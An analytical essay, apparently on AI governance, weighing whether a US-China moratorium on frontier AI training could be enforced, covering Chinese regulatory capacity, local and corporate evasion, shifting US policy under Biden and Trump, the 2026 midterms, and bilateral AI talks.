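A leader who meant to keep a halt would still have to make officials and companies comply. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. It relies on a national regulator in each country with "adequate independence from political decision-making", which could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. Some people who have considered how the plan would work in China's political system expect problems from the regulator up to the national leadership.

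China's regulators answer to the Communist Party. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the central authorities. A regulator that blocks a company for political reasons could also overlook a training run for political reasons. Enforcement of China's AI rules already has this problem, since officials carry it out in campaigns, selectively and unevenly.

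In China, much of the daily enforcement would fall to local governments, whose officials win promotion partly through growth and investment. During the 2013–2017 air pollution plan, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city that hosted a leading AI company would have similar reasons to delay inspectors or alter reports.

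China has already tried to suppress one kind of computing, bitcoin mining, which it banned in 2021. Mining takes rooms full of specialised machines and a great deal of electricity. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of world mining fell to almost nothing that summer but had recovered to about a fifth by January 2022, apparently in secret. In the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, the party secretary, Xiao Yi, had sheltered a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity. A court jailed him for life in 2023 for this and for taking bribes. Mining machines work well in small groups, so they are easier to hide than a frontier data centre, but the enforcers of a strict halt would have to find small clusters too.

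Companies could also evade the rules on their own. A laboratory might split a forbidden model into parts, train each below the threshold on smuggled chips, and combine them later, while its own review board certified its compliance. Weak boards are common in Chinese technology companies, where competition is fierce and legal liability uncertain. Companies in democracies evade rules too. Volkswagen, a German company, fitted diesel cars with software that cheated American emissions tests for years. Independent researchers in West Virginia measured the real emissions and published them, and regulators then investigated. Researchers in China would run a greater risk by doing the same.

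All of these failures could happen without anyone in Beijing breaking a promise. But American analysts who found a hidden cluster in Anhui or Guizhou could not easily tell whether a local official or Xi had approved it, and a cautious U.S. government would assume Xi had.

China's leadership might also defect once the country could make its own advanced chips. Chinese buyers now depend on foreign chips, and Washington can threaten to cut them off. The best chip they can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own chips, and guessed that they were "many years behind". An official defending export controls has reason to say so, but even if he is right, a twenty-year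 halt would probably outlast the American lead. This danger comes more from China's position than from its type of government. The United States already designs the best chips, so it has no similar dependence that would hold it to an agreement.

Civil nuclear power is the best evidence that China can make inspection work. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit Chinese sites and work with the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Neither body is independent of the party, but both are technically competent, and foreigners can check part of what they report. China has also received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A halt could likewise require competent regulators and open records rather than political independence. Beijing could add its own inspection teams and use the party committees already inside technology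 companies.

The nuclear precedent is limited, however. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which sites to offer to the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspection, and its weapons sites stay closed. Under a halt, inspectors would need access to any site that looked suspicious.

### What changed with the American election

The closest the United States had come to monitoring frontier AI by 2024 was Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and to share the results of their safety tests, but it banned nothing. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but never finished it, so Trump could end the reporting requirement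 by repealing the order alone.

Other measures survived the change of president, as the table shows.

| | Under Biden | Under Trump since January 2025 | Did the election reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | Began with the order of October 2023 | Ended on his first day | Yes |
| Government institute for testing AI models | Opened in 2023 | Continued under a new name from June 2025 | No, though its emphasis changed |
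| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 | Trump and Xi agreed on something broader in November 2026, by the American account | No |
| Limits on chip sales to China | Tightened in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Tightened, loosened and tightened again | Only in part; most changes came later |
| Safety promises by AI companies | Seven companies made voluntary promises in July 2023 | Six companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 | The earlier promises lapsed in importance, but Trump returned to the method |

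The measures that survived required little. Neither president wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and a testing institute that can't forbid a model's release places almost no burden on companies. The reporting duty was also mild, but it had become a partisan symbol and was dropped. A halt would require far more than any of these, and its chances of surviving under a new president would depend heavily on whether one party had campaigned against it.

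### Reversals within one presidency

US policy on chip exports to China changed direction repeatedly without an election. In April 2025 Trump's administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits. In July it decided to allow them. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200, which Biden's rules had blocked. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips they rent in data centres abroad.

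Trump changed course again in September 2026. He had spent most of his term removing restrictions on AI companies and was still reluctant to add guardrails that month, but he then signed an accord with six of the companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No law enforces the accord, so Trump or any of the companies could drop it as easily as they adopted it.

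Leeds, Mattes and Vogel would miss changes like these because they tested what happens when one leader replaces another. The example of a democracy that kept a twenty-year halt with probability 0.77 has the same gap, since it assumed that open withdrawal could happen only when the party in power changed. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a president withdraws between elections, the probability drops to 0.63.

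Research on personalism in elected governments offers one explanation. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright found that democracies erode more often when the governing party is a vehicle for its leader. Legislators who owe their careers to the leader rarely resist when he takes more power, while politicians who rose through an established party have more reason to defend the party. Trump did not found the Republican Party, but he had held no office before the presidency, so unlike most presidents he had not risen through his party. After officials disagreed publicly over chip restrictions, Bessent said they were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne.

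Frantz and her colleagues studied the decline of democracy, but it seems reasonable to infer that their result extends to treaties, because a party that won't resist a leader at home would probably not resist him if he left an agreement. If so, electoral turnover is only part of the risk in the United States. But elected leaders, unlike personalist autocrats, can still lose their majority in an election.

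### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen in the House (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Trump told Fox News that he would accept the results but vowed to veto Democratic bills (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*).

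From January 2027 the new Democratic majority can investigate the administration's dealings with AI companies, withhold money and block nominees. It can't easily pass a law on frontier AI, because it would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. In 1992 an opposition Congress secured a pause on nuclear tests by attaching it to a spending bill that George H. W. Bush wanted for other reasons. The Democrats could try the same with limits on AI training. A treaty would still need votes from both parties.

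The midterms also gave a first indication of how voters treat AI. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres and rejected all but one. The News' *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy* (2026) interprets this as a bad sign for developers and suggests that AI regulation could become a bigger issue in the 2028 presidential election. That might help a candidate who wanted a halt, but it could also start the kind of partisan division that damaged the Iran deal. Local opposition to data centres has much to do with electricity and water, so it may not lead to support for an agreement with China.

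### Two accounts of the same talks

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Biden was president. Under Trump, a new dialogue began in September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue within the regular trade negotiations. Days later Xi visited Washington, and both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

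The American and Chinese texts nearly match, but they name the dialogue differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

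On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's account was vaguer. As Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out, China said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. The American side has not explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to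 keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. There is also no common text to settle any later disagreement about what the two sides promised.

The dialogue may have slowed. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two countries had scheduled the next round for 27 November. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, called the status of the dialogue and the incident channel unclear and said that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

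Neither government has offered to limit AI development. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In September, China's foreign ministry had rejected calls by American AI companies to slow down and warned against spreading panic, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026).

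Chinese experts' views are more varied. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which are among the systems a halt is meant to prevent. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted market forces and evidence to set the pace, and he wanted accident reporting to be mandatory. Free Press Journal reports the views of all three.

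Many Chinese specialists expect American hostility to return when Trump leaves office, if not sooner, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article. Beijing is therefore hurrying to secure practical gains that a future president might want to keep. Critics of elections would expect a partner to behave this way. Beijing's approach also suggests a remedy, because Trump's successor would find it harder to abandon an agreement that brought Americans visible benefits. An AI halt would be poorly suited to this, since its main benefit, avoiding a disaster, would be hard to see.

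### Each country with the other's strengths

Friedman argues that *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the two governments, works only because it gives each the strengths of the other. In the scenario, an alarmed American president quickly takes charge of private laboratories and data centres. In reality, Congress controls the money, courts hear the companies' objections, and states influence where power plants go. The scenario also has China open its computing facilities to foreign auditors. The Chinese government is good at building infrastructure and directing companies, but it has little practice in truthfully disclosing military-linked work or in accepting limits on the party that outsiders could rely on.

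Friedman argues more broadly that a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks, so fear alone won't give a government abilities it has never developed. History fits this only partly, because an American government can command an industry quickly when Congress agrees. In early 1942, about two months after Pearl Harbor, the government stopped the production of civilian cars. During the Korean War, however, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress.

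His objection is weaker against a full halt than against the AI Futures Project's plan, at least for the United States. The plan requires Washington to direct research and manage a growing stock of chips, while a halt mostly requires it to forbid things, which American agencies and courts do every day. The objection still applies to China, because either agreement would depend on inspectors being able to see what the party prefers to hide.

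Friedman also doubts that the two governments could agree on who gains. The plan appeals to Beijing because it would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would find these terms the hardest to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international body. A full halt would not require sharing algorithms, but it would freeze whatever lead the United States had when the halt began.

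*AI 2040* concedes part of this. Each of its authors puts the chance that the plan happens between 3% and 15%. These low estimates answer the charge of naivety, but not Friedman's question of whether the two governments could carry out the plan even if they wanted to.

He would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, human control over nuclear use, and advance notice between the two countries, then add supervised visits to declared civilian data centres. Washington and Beijing have announced versions of the first two. Neither government has publicly offered the visits, which would be the first test of whether China can open its facilities and whether an American president can make private companies open theirs.
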